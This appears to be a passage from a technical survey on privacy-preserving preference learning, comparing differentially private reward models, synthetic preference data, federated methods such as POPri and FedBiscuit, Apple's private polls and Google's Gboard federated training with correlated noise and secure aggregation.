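3. Private clustering sorts the comparisons into five groups with similar preferences, and DP-SGD trains a linear reward model with 20 weights for each group.
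4. A language model writes five answers to each of a set of public prompts. The method picks one of the five reward models at random, giving larger groups a higher chance, and pairs its highest-scoring answer with its lowest.

With a total privacy budget of ε = 1, PCA and clustering each use 0.125, which leaves 0.75 for the reward models. The public prompts use none of the budget, and neither do the steps after the reward models, because they are post-processing.

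Gao and Yang used all 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF and had LLaMA-7B-chat write the answers. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model, first to imitate the winning answers and then with DPO on the pairs. Pythia answered 1,000 test prompts, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the human-preferred one in the dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged Pythia's answer better.

| ε | Synthetic data, imitation only | Synthetic data, imitation and DPO | Real data with DP-SGD, imitation and DPO |
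|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.9% | 55.1% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 56.0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| 4 | 55.0% | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| 8 | 55.6% | 56.9% | 36.9% |
| No noise | 56.0% | 57.5% | 38.7% |

Before any of this training, Pythia won 12.1% of the time. Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and DPO added at most 1.6 points. Gao and Yang also used the private reward to choose which of LLaMA's answers Pythia imitated, so the reward may have contributed more than 1.6 points. To measure its contribution, they would have needed a run in which Pythia imitated LLaMA answers chosen at random.

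A partial check on OpenAssistant, another preference dataset, used ε = 4. The model trained privately on the original data won 6.1% of comparisons. Replacing the answers with LLaMA's raised this to 9.5%, and the full method reached 11.9%. Replacing the answers therefore accounts for about 60% of the full method's improvement.

The 20-weight models themselves seem to lose little accuracy by being simple. On HH-RLHF, a linear reward model picked the human-preferred answer 66% of the time, compared with 62% for a fully trained GPT-2. Changing the number of directions to 10 or 30 lowered the OpenAssistant result by less than a point.

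The privacy unit is again one complete record, but the guarantee has two weaknesses. Gao and Yang set δ to one divided by the number of records, instead of well below it. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would meet that δ. As written, the algorithm also uses exact group sizes, which depend on private records but are not included in the privacy accounting. Adding a little noise to the sizes would fix this with little downside.

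Gao and Yang also tried the membership inference attack of Feng and colleagues on models trained with OpenAssistant data. It did no better than guessing against DPPrefSyn, with an AUC of about 0.51 at ε = 4. But the AUC was just as low without any privacy noise, so the result is little evidence of what the noise does. Gao and Yang attacked only the language models, which had never trained on the private records, and not the reward models that had.

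### One random number per comparison

The DPO method of Jiang and colleagues keeps the noise small without making the model small. It protects only the label, so its privacy unit is narrower than in the other two methods. For each comparison, DPO computes a number ψ (psi) between 0 and 1, which is larger the more the model still favours the rejected answer. This number scales the gradient, and flipping the label changes it to ψ − 1. The method replaces ψ with

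ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1),

and otherwise with

ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1).

The average is exactly ψ, which is 0.5 at the start of training. At that point, with ε = 1, the method uses 1.08 in 73% of cases and −1.08 in the other 27%.

The training program applies this by multiplying each comparison's loss by a random weight, so it never has to handle individual gradients. Jiang and colleagues found that DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary DPO for a 3-billion-parameter model, and larger models ran out of memory. Their own method took almost no extra time and worked with 32 billion parameters. This table shows its accuracy on HH-RLHF test pairs:

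| Model | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 61.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

At ε = 0.5, larger Qwen models did better, with 63.2% at 7 billion parameters, 65.6% at 14 billion and 65.2% at 32 billion. When GPT-4.1 judged written answers at the same ε, the private models won 40% to 49% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, depending on the model.

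Jiang and colleagues argue that the method works well partly because gradients vary mainly along a few directions. If that also holds for reward models, a smaller pool than the yardstick gives may be enough. In a sample of 32 gradients, they found that 20 directions explained 89% of the variation. But 32 gradients can span at most 32 directions, and 20 of those would explain 63% even if the gradients were unrelated. The variation is therefore somewhat concentrated, but the sample is too small to show how many directions matter for the whole dataset.

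Before DPO, Jiang and colleagues fine-tune the model on both answers equally, so this step also avoids using the labels. Developers often train the model to imitate only the preferred answers, which would reveal the preferences.

### Does HH-RLHF identify its raters?

To turn any of these results into a rater-level guarantee, a developer has to know how many records each person supplied. The public preference data do not include this. Baselight, which hosts a copy, lists only two columns, for the chosen and rejected texts. Anthropic's documentation describes an identifier for each person in a separate set of red-team transcripts, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, but the three methods used the preference comparisons, not those transcripts.

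OpenAssistant has a similar gap. The copy on Hugging Face gives a user ID for the author of each message and a rank for competing replies, but not who ranked them. Gao and Yang could not check whether their clusters matched real groups of raters, so they had GPT-4 write answers for two invented groups, schoolchildren and PhD students. The clusters separated the groups almost perfectly, but the test had no privacy noise and the two styles were deliberately very different.

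According to Anthropic's paper on HH-RLHF, which HackerNoon republished, crowdworkers wrote the prompts while asking the models for help with their own tasks or trying to provoke harmful answers. The prompts may therefore reveal something about the people who wrote them. Jiang and colleagues treat the prompts as public, so their privacy guarantee does not cover them.

### From one record to three hundred

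Over several records from one person, ε adds up as it does for labels, but δ grows much faster. Changing two of a person's records means applying the definition twice, which gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D″) ∈ O] + (1 + e^ε) · δ,

where D″ differs from D in both records. After k records, the total ε is kε and the total δ is

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

The table applies this to the guarantees in the Gemma experiment, with δ = 0.00001 per record. Once δ reaches 1, the guarantee provides no privacy.

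| Records from one person | Total at ε = 0.5 per record | Total at ε = 1 per record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 | ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 |
| 5 | ε = 2.5, δ = 0.0002 | ε = 5, δ = 0.0009 |
| 10 | ε = 5, δ = 0.002 | ε = 10, δ = 0.13 |
| 20 | ε = 10, δ = 0.34 | No guarantee |
| 300 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

At ε = 1 per record, the published guarantee gives no assurance of privacy to a person with 13 records. A developer who knew how the records were spread over the training batches might be able to calculate a tighter bound, but the public data are not enough to do so.

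The guarantee of Jiang and colleagues has no δ, so only ε grows. For 300 labels at ε = 1 each, it reaches 300.

Gao and Yang also count the privacy loss only once across their five separate groups of records, and Cho and Sun do the same for the baseline that splits the data in half. For people, this is valid only if nobody appears in more than one group, as when raters are split by country. A person with hundreds of records is likely to appear in every group, so the privacy losses for that person add up.

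### A rater-level version with 20 weights

If every HH-RLHF rater had supplied 300 comparisons, the dataset would represent about 540 people. The rater-level algorithms tested on 1,800 raters could then apply, including the one that averages each person's gradients before clipping. By the yardstick, a linear reward model with 2,049 weights would have noise about three times as long as the clipping limit over 100 rounds at ε = 1. With 20 weights, the ratio would be about 0.3, within the target of one half. Five groups with 20 weights each would need about 750 raters, more than the hypothetical 540.

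Choosing the 20 directions could require more raters than using them. PCA uses the 1,024 by 1,024 covariance matrix of the feature differences. Even if 20 directions shared all the variation equally and each rater supplied many varied comparisons, it would take roughly 1,000 raters for the signal in each direction to match the Gaussian noise added at ε = 1.

If the text is public, a developer can find the directions with uncentred PCA and use none of the privacy budget. Reversing a label changes the sign of the feature difference, but uncentred PCA multiplies each difference by itself, so the sign disappears and the directions depend only on the text. If the text is private, the developer can find directions from answers to public prompts, though these directions may miss what the raters care about.

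Even the forty InstructGPT contractors could train a 20-weight reward model in one round at ε = 1 if its directions came from public text. The noise would be about 42% of the clipping limit if they all agreed. At their actual rate of agreement, it would be about 62% of the remaining signal. No one has tested how accurate such a model would be.

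## Preferences collected from users' devices

A company with millions of users can collect preferences from their phones instead of hiring raters. Each phone contributes little, but there can be thousands of times as many phones as contractors. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents POPri, an algorithm for this that combines secure aggregation, noise that protects everything on one device, and training on preference pairs. However, its preferences come from a similarity formula instead of human choices.

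### How POPri works

The aim is a small model that predicts the next word in users' private texts. Each round has five steps:

1. Llama 3, a public language model with 8 billion parameters, writes ten short texts for each of 1,800 prompts.
2. The server turns each of the 18,000 texts into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and sends the embeddings to the devices.
3. Each device scores every synthetic text by its average cosine similarity to the private texts on the device. Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
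4. The device clips its list of 18,000 scores to a length of 1 and adds a small share of Gaussian noise. Secure aggregation gives the server only the noisy total for each text.
5. For each prompt, the text with the highest total becomes the chosen answer and the text with the fifth-highest becomes the rejected one. The server trains the language model on these 1,800 pairs with DPO.

The next round starts from the tuned model. After 20 rounds, the server uses the tuned model to write a million synthetic texts and trains the small model, DistilGPT2, on them. DistilGPT2 has 82 million parameters and can run on a phone. The 8-billion-parameter model never leaves the server.

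Rejecting the fifth-ranked of the ten texts gave a final accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 66.4% for rejecting the last. Hou and colleagues explain that the last text is too unlike anything on the devices to make an informative comparison. The second-ranked text would be so close to the first that noise could easily swap them.

### Results with simulated devices

The tests used abstracts from the biology preprint site bioRxiv and speeches from legislatures in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each abstract or speech stood in for one device. The table shows how often the small model predicted the next word correctly, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.000003 for the private methods.

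| Training | bioRxiv | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No private data | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| Noisy gradients from devices (DP-FedAvg) | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| Private Evolution, an earlier synthetic-text method | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Private texts without privacy | 72.2% | 74.5% |

On the bioRxiv data, POPri closed 68% of the accuracy gap between using no private data and using private data without protection. Its accuracy was exactly the same at ε = 7, so privacy noise did not cause the remaining gap.

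These results assume that every device takes part in every round, which means 72,000 devices for bioRxiv (although the dataset's description counts 57,000 abstracts) and 133,000 for the speeches. Phones are often offline, so a developer would sample some of them each round. If 1,000 of the 72,000 take part per round, the noise on each total can fall from 19.3 to 1.14 at the same ε, but that guarantee holds only against outsiders. The server picks the devices, so it knows which ones take part. Against the server, a device that takes part once has a guarantee of only about ε = 4 by Balle and Wang's condition.

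The privacy unit in the speech data is also narrower than a person, since a politician who gave fifty speeches counts as fifty devices.

The tests leave some doubt about how much the devices' scores contribute. Hou and colleagues report that accuracy hardly depended on the number of devices, which was as low as 1,000 in some settings. With 1,000 devices and ε = 1, the noise on each total is at least 2.6 times as large as a typical total, so most pairs would be chosen almost at random. If accuracy held up in that case, most of the gain came from something other than the scores, perhaps the public model's own writing.

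### Likeness to private text

POPri's scores measure how much a synthetic text resembles what is on a device. A clumsy text about the right subject can score higher than a well-written one about something else. Such scores suit a keyboard, which should predict what people write. But users never see the synthetic texts, and their devices also hold messages they disliked or never read, so the scores would not teach a reward model which answers people find helpful or honest.

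Hou and colleagues also point out that if the public model generates only English text and a user's texts are all in Spanish, the device still has to score the English texts. Its scores may then reinforce a model that is useless to that user.

The same pipeline could collect human preferences if users compared pairs of answers themselves. No single user would judge 18,000 texts, but users could divide the work. At ε = 1, the break-even number is 56 raters per pair, so one human verdict for each of the 1,800 prompts would take about 100,000 users if each judged one pair. At ε = 8, it would take about 2,600.

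### Why a short list needs fewer people than a gradient

Suppose forty people each choose their favourite of ten answers, and half pick the same one while the rest spread their votes evenly. With distributed Gaussian noise at ε = 1, the most popular answer still wins more than 99% of the time. If the same forty people trained a linear reward model with 2,048 weights, the length of the noise vector would be 4.2 times the clipping limit after one round.

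Whether the system sums votes or gradients, it limits each person's contribution to a fixed length and adds the same amount of noise to every number in the sum. A vote puts the whole contribution on one number. A gradient spreads it over all d weights, so each weight typically gets 1/√d of it, which is about 2% for 2,048 weights and 0.1% for a million.

A longer list of candidates adds few votes to the lead the favourite needs. The favourite only has to beat whichever other candidate gains most from the noise, and the largest of many noise values grows slowly as the list gets longer. At ε = 1, that largest value is typically about 6 votes among ten candidates, 12 among a thousand and 18 among a million.

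POPri falls between the two. Each device scores all 18,000 texts, so its contribution is spread out like a gradient, but over far fewer numbers than DistilGPT2's 82 million parameters. The next table applies the measure from the InstructGPT case to both, using the paper's noise levels for 20 rounds. The target is again a noise vector half as long as the clipping limit.

| Each device sends | Noise / clipping limit with 72,000 devices, ε = 1 | Devices needed, ε = 1 | Devices needed, ε = 7 |
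|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 scores | 0.04 | 5,200 | 900 |
| 82 million gradient values | 2.4 | 350,000 | 61,000 |

Using scores requires about 67 times fewer devices, makes each upload about 4,600 times smaller, and cuts the computing time on a device from 4.8 seconds to 0.01 seconds. But the server needs nearly four hours of GPU time per round.

The accuracy results do not isolate this advantage. Gradient training reached 61.7% on bioRxiv at both ε = 1 and ε = 7, although the noise at ε = 7 is almost six times smaller. Something other than noise must have limited accuracy, possibly the small number of training rounds. Kairouz and colleagues used 1,500 rounds, compared with 20 here.

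Private Evolution, the earlier method, uses real votes, with each private text voting for the synthetic text closest to it. When Hou and colleagues tried this in POPri, it worked much worse. With 18,000 candidates, all ten texts for a prompt often got no votes, so the preference among them came from noise. Voting works best when the list is short enough for individual candidates to collect many votes, and it ranks only the candidates the server offers.

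### Apple's polls

Apple has used votes of this kind on real phones. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes two polls of users who have opted in to sharing device analytics.

Apple's Genmoji are custom emoji that users create from descriptions such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple polls randomly selected devices for a particular fragment of a description. A device may send the true answer, a different fragment chosen at random or a report of no match. The reply carries no IP address or identifier that could link it to an Apple account.

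The second poll helps Apple write realistic emails for testing and training features such as email summaries. Apple generates many synthetic emails and sends their embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a few of the user's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal indicating the closest one. If devices often select an invitation to play tennis, Apple can create variants about other sports and put them in the next poll. As in POPri, the poll measures similarity and involves no human judgement.

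Apple sets the rate of random replies so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. Randomised response shows why such a threshold arises. Suppose 10,000 phones use it to answer a yes-or-no question with ε = 1. Even if nobody has used the term, about 2,700 phones reply yes. After the company corrects for the random replies, its estimate is still typically off by about 96 people. A company that checks thousands of terms should ignore counts below about four times that, or 380 people, to avoid false discoveries. With a million phones, the threshold would rise to 3,800 people but fall from 3.8% to 0.38% of the pool. Apple does not give its ε or the number of phones it polls, so these figures are only illustrative.

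Secure aggregation would greatly reduce the number of devices needed. Suppose a poll offers 100 synthetic emails and 10% of devices choose the same one. With randomised response over all 100 options at ε = 1, a device sends its true choice only 2.7% of the time, so about 55,000 devices must reply before the favourite stands out by four standard deviations. More efficient forms of local noise still need thousands of devices. With secure aggregation and distributed noise, about 150 are enough.

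Apple does not appear to use these polls to train its reward model. Its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (July 2025), describes a reward model trained on a large set of collected preferences. Human graders disagreed on 20% to 30% of a sample. The report also says that Apple did not use private user data or interactions to train its foundation models.

That policy has since changed. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quotes press reports from September 2026 that iOS 27 asks users who turn on Siri AI whether they want to share audio and text. Apple will use what they share to train its foundation models, and reviewers may see some of it. The private polls remain, since Apple's privacy notice from the same month still allows it to collect aggregated trends from devices that share analytics. But users who opt in to the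 new setting give Apple the content itself, without any noise to protect it.

### FedBiscuit's preference selectors

Devices can also train a model on their users' actual choices. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early system that trains a preference selector, a model that reads a prompt and two answers and outputs A or B. A selector takes less computing power to train than a reward model that scores each answer separately.

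In the simpler version, FedBis, the server sends the selector to a few clients. Each client trains it for 30 steps on its own labels, and the server averages the results. After 500 rounds, the selector chooses one answer from each pair of answers to the server's own prompts, and DPO trains a language model on those choices. The second version, FedBiscuit, groups clients with similar tastes, trains three or five selectors and uses their majority vote.

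One test used 92,858 comparisons of summaries from an earlier OpenAI project, which had recorded who made each comparison. The 53 hired raters served as the clients, with five taking part in each round. The group was not much larger than InstructGPT's, and each rater had made between one and 12,985 comparisons. The other test divided 260,814 comparisons of Reddit answers among 200 artificial clients, with ten taking part in each round.

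The table shows how often Auto-J, an AI judge, preferred the tuned Gemma-2B model's summaries to human-written ones. Before preference training, the rate was 67.3%. Training the language model directly on the clients with DPO lowered it to 49.0%.

| Selector | FedBis | FedBiscuit, three selectors | FedBiscuit, five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
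| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |

All the selectors helped, but grouping the clients helped only with Gemma. Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest that there was little disagreement to capture, because OpenAI's labellers met regularly to agree on standards. The smallest selector gave the best result, which is hard to explain. The study did not compare its selectors with one trained on all the labels in one place, so it is unclear how much keeping the labels on the clients reduced performance. In the Reddit test, the gains were small: the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 2.4% to at most 4.6% for Gemma-2B and from 4.8% to at most 5.6% for LLaMA-2-7B.

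Neither version adds privacy noise. The appendix recommends secure aggregation to hide each client's selector from the server, but the finished selector could still reveal labels. By the yardstick, an adapter with a million weights trained for 500 rounds would need about 170,000 clients at ε = 1 and 27,000 at ε = 8. With 53 workers at ε = 1, the noise would be about 1,600 times as long as the clipping limit. If the server weighted workers by their number of comparisons, even more noise would be needed to hide the busiest worker, who would count for 14% of the average instead of 2%.

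### What the sum hides from personalised models

Suppose 500 users like short answers and 500 like long ones. Their encrypted votes add up to a tie, as they would if all 1,000 were indifferent. A developer who wants a reward model for each taste has to tell these cases apart, but secure aggregation hides who voted for what. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) lists two existing ways to handle differences between clients: grouping similar ones, and giving all clients a shared starting model that adapts quickly.

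Grouping usually requires some information about each client. In FedBiscuit, clients report their loss on every selector, and a low loss on one selector reveals which group a client belongs to. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* describes FedVPA-GP, which represents each client's preferences as a list of numbers. The server collects these lists and clusters them. A plain encrypted sum would hide both the losses and the lists.

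*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats whole countries as clients. Each country's preference model scores the language model's answers, and the server receives every group's scores separately, as in *APPA*. The countries' scores have no added noise. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) also combines clients' reward signals instead of averaging their parameters, but for models that handle images and text.

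Some of these methods could work with encrypted sums. A FedBiscuit client could compute its own losses, choose a selector and hide its choice with the same blocks of numbers that can hide a rater's political outlook. But the server could no longer keep the groups equal in size, as FedBiscuit does, because it could not see which clients to move.

The adaptive rule that Srewa and colleagues favour gives more weight to countries that the model has served badly. This rule would need only a few sums. Each country knows its own past scores, so it could calculate its weight using those scores and one encrypted total, then add its weighted score to a second encrypted total. Another rule in the study uses the lowest score from any country, which a single sum cannot provide.

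The alternative is to keep the personal part of the model on the device. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) average a shared base model across clients and leave a small adapter on each one. The server needs only a sum to update the base model, so secure aggregation would fit. They report reward accuracy competitive with ordinary federated DPO, a modest result for a method meant to serve each client better.

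*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, using data from 34 real annotators of summaries and 40 artificial clients. The artificial clients were in four groups with opposing preferences, such as for elementary or PhD-level explanations. With ten clients in each group, the shared reward model was right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, because the groups' preferences cancelled out. After ten training steps on each client's own labels, its average accuracy rose to 93.5%. Starting instead from a model trained only on the client's own group gave 91.5%.

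Kim and colleagues attribute this to the shared model learning to tell two styles apart, which leaves each client to learn only which one its user likes. Their training procedure adds neither noise nor encryption, but it would suit secure aggregation because the personal step releases nothing. The procedure would not work for the small linear reward models that need the fewest raters. Those models have fixed features, so opposing preferences cancel completely and leave only noise. Learning better features means training more weights, which takes a larger pool of raters.

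The benefit also shrinks when the groups are unequal, because the shared model favours the majority. Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD, finds the groups during training and samples clients evenly from them, which requires the server to know which group each client belongs to. Devices could instead balance the groups themselves. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, members of the large groups could send zeros in two rounds out of three, and the masks would hide this. The sum would then include the preferences of only 20 clients on average, instead of 40, with the same amount of noise.

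Personal models also need many labels from each person. The artificial clients had about 1,300 each, and Kim and colleagues kept only real annotators with at least 100 comparisons in each of three parts of the data. A phone user who gives five labels can help train the shared model but provides little data for adapting it to their own preferences. FedVPA-GP tries to help such users by letting each client draw on estimates of other clients' tastes, but this requires clients to share the information that encryption would hide.

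## Google's keyboard: private training with millions of devices

Google has trained parts of Gboard, its phone keyboard, under a formal privacy guarantee since February 2022, according to its white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023). The guarantee covers everything on one device, which is equivalent to rater-level privacy for someone with a single phone. The models predict words rather than preferences, but they learn from clipped updates with Gaussian noise, as a private reward model would, and they work in a real product.

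### The 2023 models

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of these models. Some suggest the next word, and others re-rank candidate words while the user types. They have 2.4, 4.4 or 6.4 million parameters, depending on vocabulary size.

In each round, at least 6,500 phones download the current model, train it on their users' typing and send back the clipped change in its parameters. The server adds up the changes and adds noise with a multiplier of 7. Training the next-word models took 530 to 3,600 rounds, on estimated populations of 0.8 to 16.6 million devices.

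Xu and colleagues measure privacy in ρ (rho), the unit of concentrated differential privacy. A single release with noise multiplier z has ρ = 1/(2z²), and the ρ values of separate releases add up. The models had ρ between 0.25 and 1.86, which gives ε between 4.49 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Even ε = 4.49 is a much weaker guarantee than ε = 1.

Google tested the new models on live users. In five European countries, the models replaced n-gram models, which predict from counts of short word sequences. Users picked the suggestions 3% to 8% more often, and accuracy rose by 8% to 12%. For US English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese, where the new models replaced neural networks trained without privacy, the pick rate changed by between −0.4% and +0.2%, and accuracy rose by 0.1% to 0.4%. These comparisons don't isolate the noise's effect on performance, because Google improved the training recipe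 at the same time.

### Noise on blocks of rounds

A trained model is the running total of its updates. If the server adds fresh noise in every round, the model after 2,000 rounds contains 2,000 draws of noise. The 2023 models used an algorithm called DP-FTRL, which instead adds noise to the sums of updates over blocks of one, two, four, eight and more rounds. To get the total after seven rounds, the server adds the noisy sums for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7. That total contains three draws of noise instead of seven, and no total in the first 2,000 rounds contains more than ten.

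The noise in different rounds is now **correlated**, in that a later round removes much of the noise an earlier one added. But each contribution enters up to eleven blocks, and each block weakens privacy somewhat.

Over a long training run, noise added to blocks builds up much less than fresh noise added in each round. A phone could contribute to the Brazilian model up to three times, for a total privacy loss of ρ = 0.45. Fresh noise with a multiplier of 1.8 would give the same guarantee, but over 3,600 rounds the noise on each weight would build up to a standard deviation of 110 clipping limits, compared with at most 23 for noise on blocks.

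### Why a small population gets less privacy

When a phone contributes twice to the same block, its two contributions add up, and the privacy loss for that block quadruples. The guarantee therefore depends on how often a phone takes part and how far apart its contributions are. Google enforces the gap with a timer on each phone, usually set to two to six days.

A larger population can leave longer gaps between a phone's turns. If every phone takes its turn, the gap is the population divided by 6,500. The table compares the next-word models with the smallest and largest populations, both of which are for Portuguese.

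| | Portugal | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated devices | 0.83 million | 16.6 million |
| Rounds of training | 530 | 3,600 |
| Longest possible gap | 127 rounds | 2,553 rounds |
| Shortest actual gap | 54 rounds | 909 rounds |
| Most contributions from one device | 8 | 3 |
| Privacy cost (ρ) | 1.86 | 0.45 |

Brazil's model trained for nearly seven times as many rounds as Portugal's, with a quarter of the privacy loss. The difference comes from how many contributions each phone makes and how many of them fall in the same block. A single contribution to a block adds 1/(2 × 7²), or 1/98, to the privacy loss, which we count as one unit. In the worst case, a Brazilian phone's three contributions fall in separate blocks at each of the ten smallest block sizes, which adds 30 units. At 1,024 rounds, two of them share a block and the third is in another (2² + 1² = 5 units). At 2,048 rounds, all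 three share a block (3² = 9 units). The total is 44/98, or 0.45. The same calculation for Portugal gives 180/98, or 1.84, and more than a third of that comes from one block of 512 rounds that contains all eight of a phone's contributions.

More phones per round also help. On several Gboard tasks, Xu and colleagues found that 500 phones per round with a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same final quality as 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7. The ratio of noise to signal is the same, but the privacy loss from each block is 168 times smaller with 6,500 phones. A developer with few participants can therefore still train a good model but can't give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

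### Why 2.3 clipping limits of noise was tolerable

By the yardstick from the InstructGPT case, noise should be at most half as long as the clipping limit. For a Gboard model with 4.4 million parameters, the figure for one round is

7 × √4,400,000 / 6,500 ≈ 2.3.

The noise in a round was thus more than twice as large as the strongest possible signal, yet the models worked. If anything, this ratio is too low, because the server replaces old noise with new when a block ends, which makes an average step about 1.4 times as noisy.

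The main reason is that the signal accumulates over many rounds, while correlated noise hardly does. After 2,000 rounds, the noise in the total is at most 7 times the clipping limit. If the average update has a consistent part of only 1% of the limit, the signal in the total is 20 times the limit. The noise is also spread over 4.4 million weights, so each round adds noise of only about 0.1% of the limit in any single direction.

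Google also pretrained each model on text from public web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training in one test. The private rounds only had to teach the model how phone typing differs from web text.

The yardstick assumes fresh noise in each round, and half a clipping limit of noise per round adds up to 22 limits over 2,000 rounds. Gboard's noise over a whole run was only a third of that, so its example does not show that reward models need fewer raters than the yardstick gives.

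### Subtracting old noise

*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) replaces the blocks with a more direct way to cancel noise. In each round, the server draws fresh noise and subtracts a decayed portion of the noise from earlier rounds. It stores the old noise in four model-sized buffers that decay at different rates. The block method needs about eleven such buffers. BandMF, a rival method, needs hundreds and requires the developer to estimate the number of rounds and the gap between contributions in advance.

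The Indonesian model gives the clearest comparison because both versions trained for 2,350 rounds with nearly the same gap between contributions. The new noise lowered ε from 9.29 to 3.93, and accuracy rose slightly, from 5.80% to 5.87%.

The gap between Brazil and Portugal remained. A Brazilian model trained with 12,000 phones per round reached ε = 0.98 after 2,000 rounds, while a model in Portugal trained with 6,000 phones per round reached ε = 8.19 after only 320. Population size isn't the only factor. Google launched a Mexican Spanish model at ε = 11.58, although Xu and colleagues had estimated that population at about 10 million. By May 2025, every Gboard language model trained on users' phones had a formal privacy guarantee.

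### From phones to raters

HelpSteer3 had the largest rater pool of the datasets above, with just over 6,400 people, slightly too few for one Gboard round. A developer training for 1,000 rounds with cohorts close to that size would have to use every rater in every round. With fresh noise and a multiplier of 7, the privacy loss would be ρ = 1,000/98, or about 10, which is equivalent to an ε of about 40. Adding noise to blocks of rounds would increase the loss, because each rater would contribute to every round of every block. Correlated noise helps only when a person's contributions are far apart, which requires a pool many times larger than one round's cohort.

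A phone also provides a better signal than a rater. It holds many typed words, and people who write the same language mostly agree on which words follow which. A preference label is one bit, and the InstructGPT contractors disagreed with each other more than a quarter of the time. A reward model may therefore tolerate less noise than a keyboard model of the same size.

Pretraining does apply to reward models, which normally start from a trained language model. Google's method of choosing the noise also applies. It uses public data to find a ratio of noise to participants that still gives a good model, then raises both in proportion until the privacy guarantee is strong enough. A developer could find this ratio with public preference data before recruiting any raters.

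### Two models with encryption

Xu and colleagues also used secure aggregation for two next-word models, one for US English and one for Spanish in Spain. The masks work only on whole numbers, so each phone multiplied its clipped update by a large factor s and rotated it at random, which spreads unusually large values over all the weights. It then rounded each number up or down at random, so that the result was correct on average.

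Rounding can make an update longer than the clipping limit C, so the noise has to hide slightly more. The phone repeated the rounding until the squared length, after undoing the scaling, was at most

C² + d/(4s²) + C/s + √d/(2s²),

where d is the number of weights. The privacy calculation then used this larger limit. With C = 5, 4.4 million weights and s = 1,500, the limit grows by only 1%, and each weight takes 21 bits to send. A larger s would reduce the rounding error further but lengthen the message.

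The encrypted US model had a much lower ρ than the unencrypted one, 0.25 compared with 1.31, because it trained for 1,360 rounds instead of 2,800 and a phone could contribute at most twice instead of seven times. Encryption did not cause the difference, and in Spain the encrypted model had the higher ρ, 0.52 compared with 0.35. Xu and colleagues say training with encryption was notably slower but give no figure.

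For both models, the server added the noise after decrypting the exact sum. The technical paper states explicitly that the phones did not add it, although Google's white paper describes the US model as combining secure aggregation with distributed differential privacy, in which phones add the noise. The guarantee therefore protected users from anyone who studied the finished model, but not from Google's server, which they had to trust to add the noise and discard the exact sums.

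In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) explain why Google did not have phones add the noise for its keyboard. Google had done this for an Android model that helps users select text, but the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee. The most efficient methods either choose participants at random and in secret or use noise that depends on earlier rounds. A phone that contributes once and goes offline cannot store old noise and subtract it later, as a server can.

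They also point to an unsolved weakness of secure aggregation. A malicious server could fill a round with fake phones, which would expose the real ones just as colluding raters do. If 6,499 of 6,500 phones were fake and each real phone added only its share of the noise, the real update would have about 1% of the planned noise.

### Training inside secure hardware

In September 2026, Google described a replacement for this system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) moves the training into **trusted execution environments**, sealed-off areas of a server. The processor encrypts their memory, so even the server's operator should not be able to read it. It can also prove to outsiders which program is running inside, a process called attestation. Phones no longer compute updates. They upload encrypted training data once, and the server does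 the rest:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, along with a policy that lists which programs may decrypt the data.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its data under that policy and uploads it.
3. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, gives the decryption keys only to the listed programs.
4. The program trains the model, clips each device's contribution, adds the noise and releases only the noisy result.

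Anyone can read the published program to check that it adds the noise, which nobody outside Google could do before. The system also guards against less obvious leaks. Suppose the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from round 200 or later, but not from round 195, because it would then release the round 200 model again with different noise, and averaging the two versions would remove some of the noise.

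Privacy noise is more efficient when all the data is in one place. The old system trained a Japanese model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with contributions from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices. It was more likely to select phones that were often available, or available at unpopular hours. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them equally.

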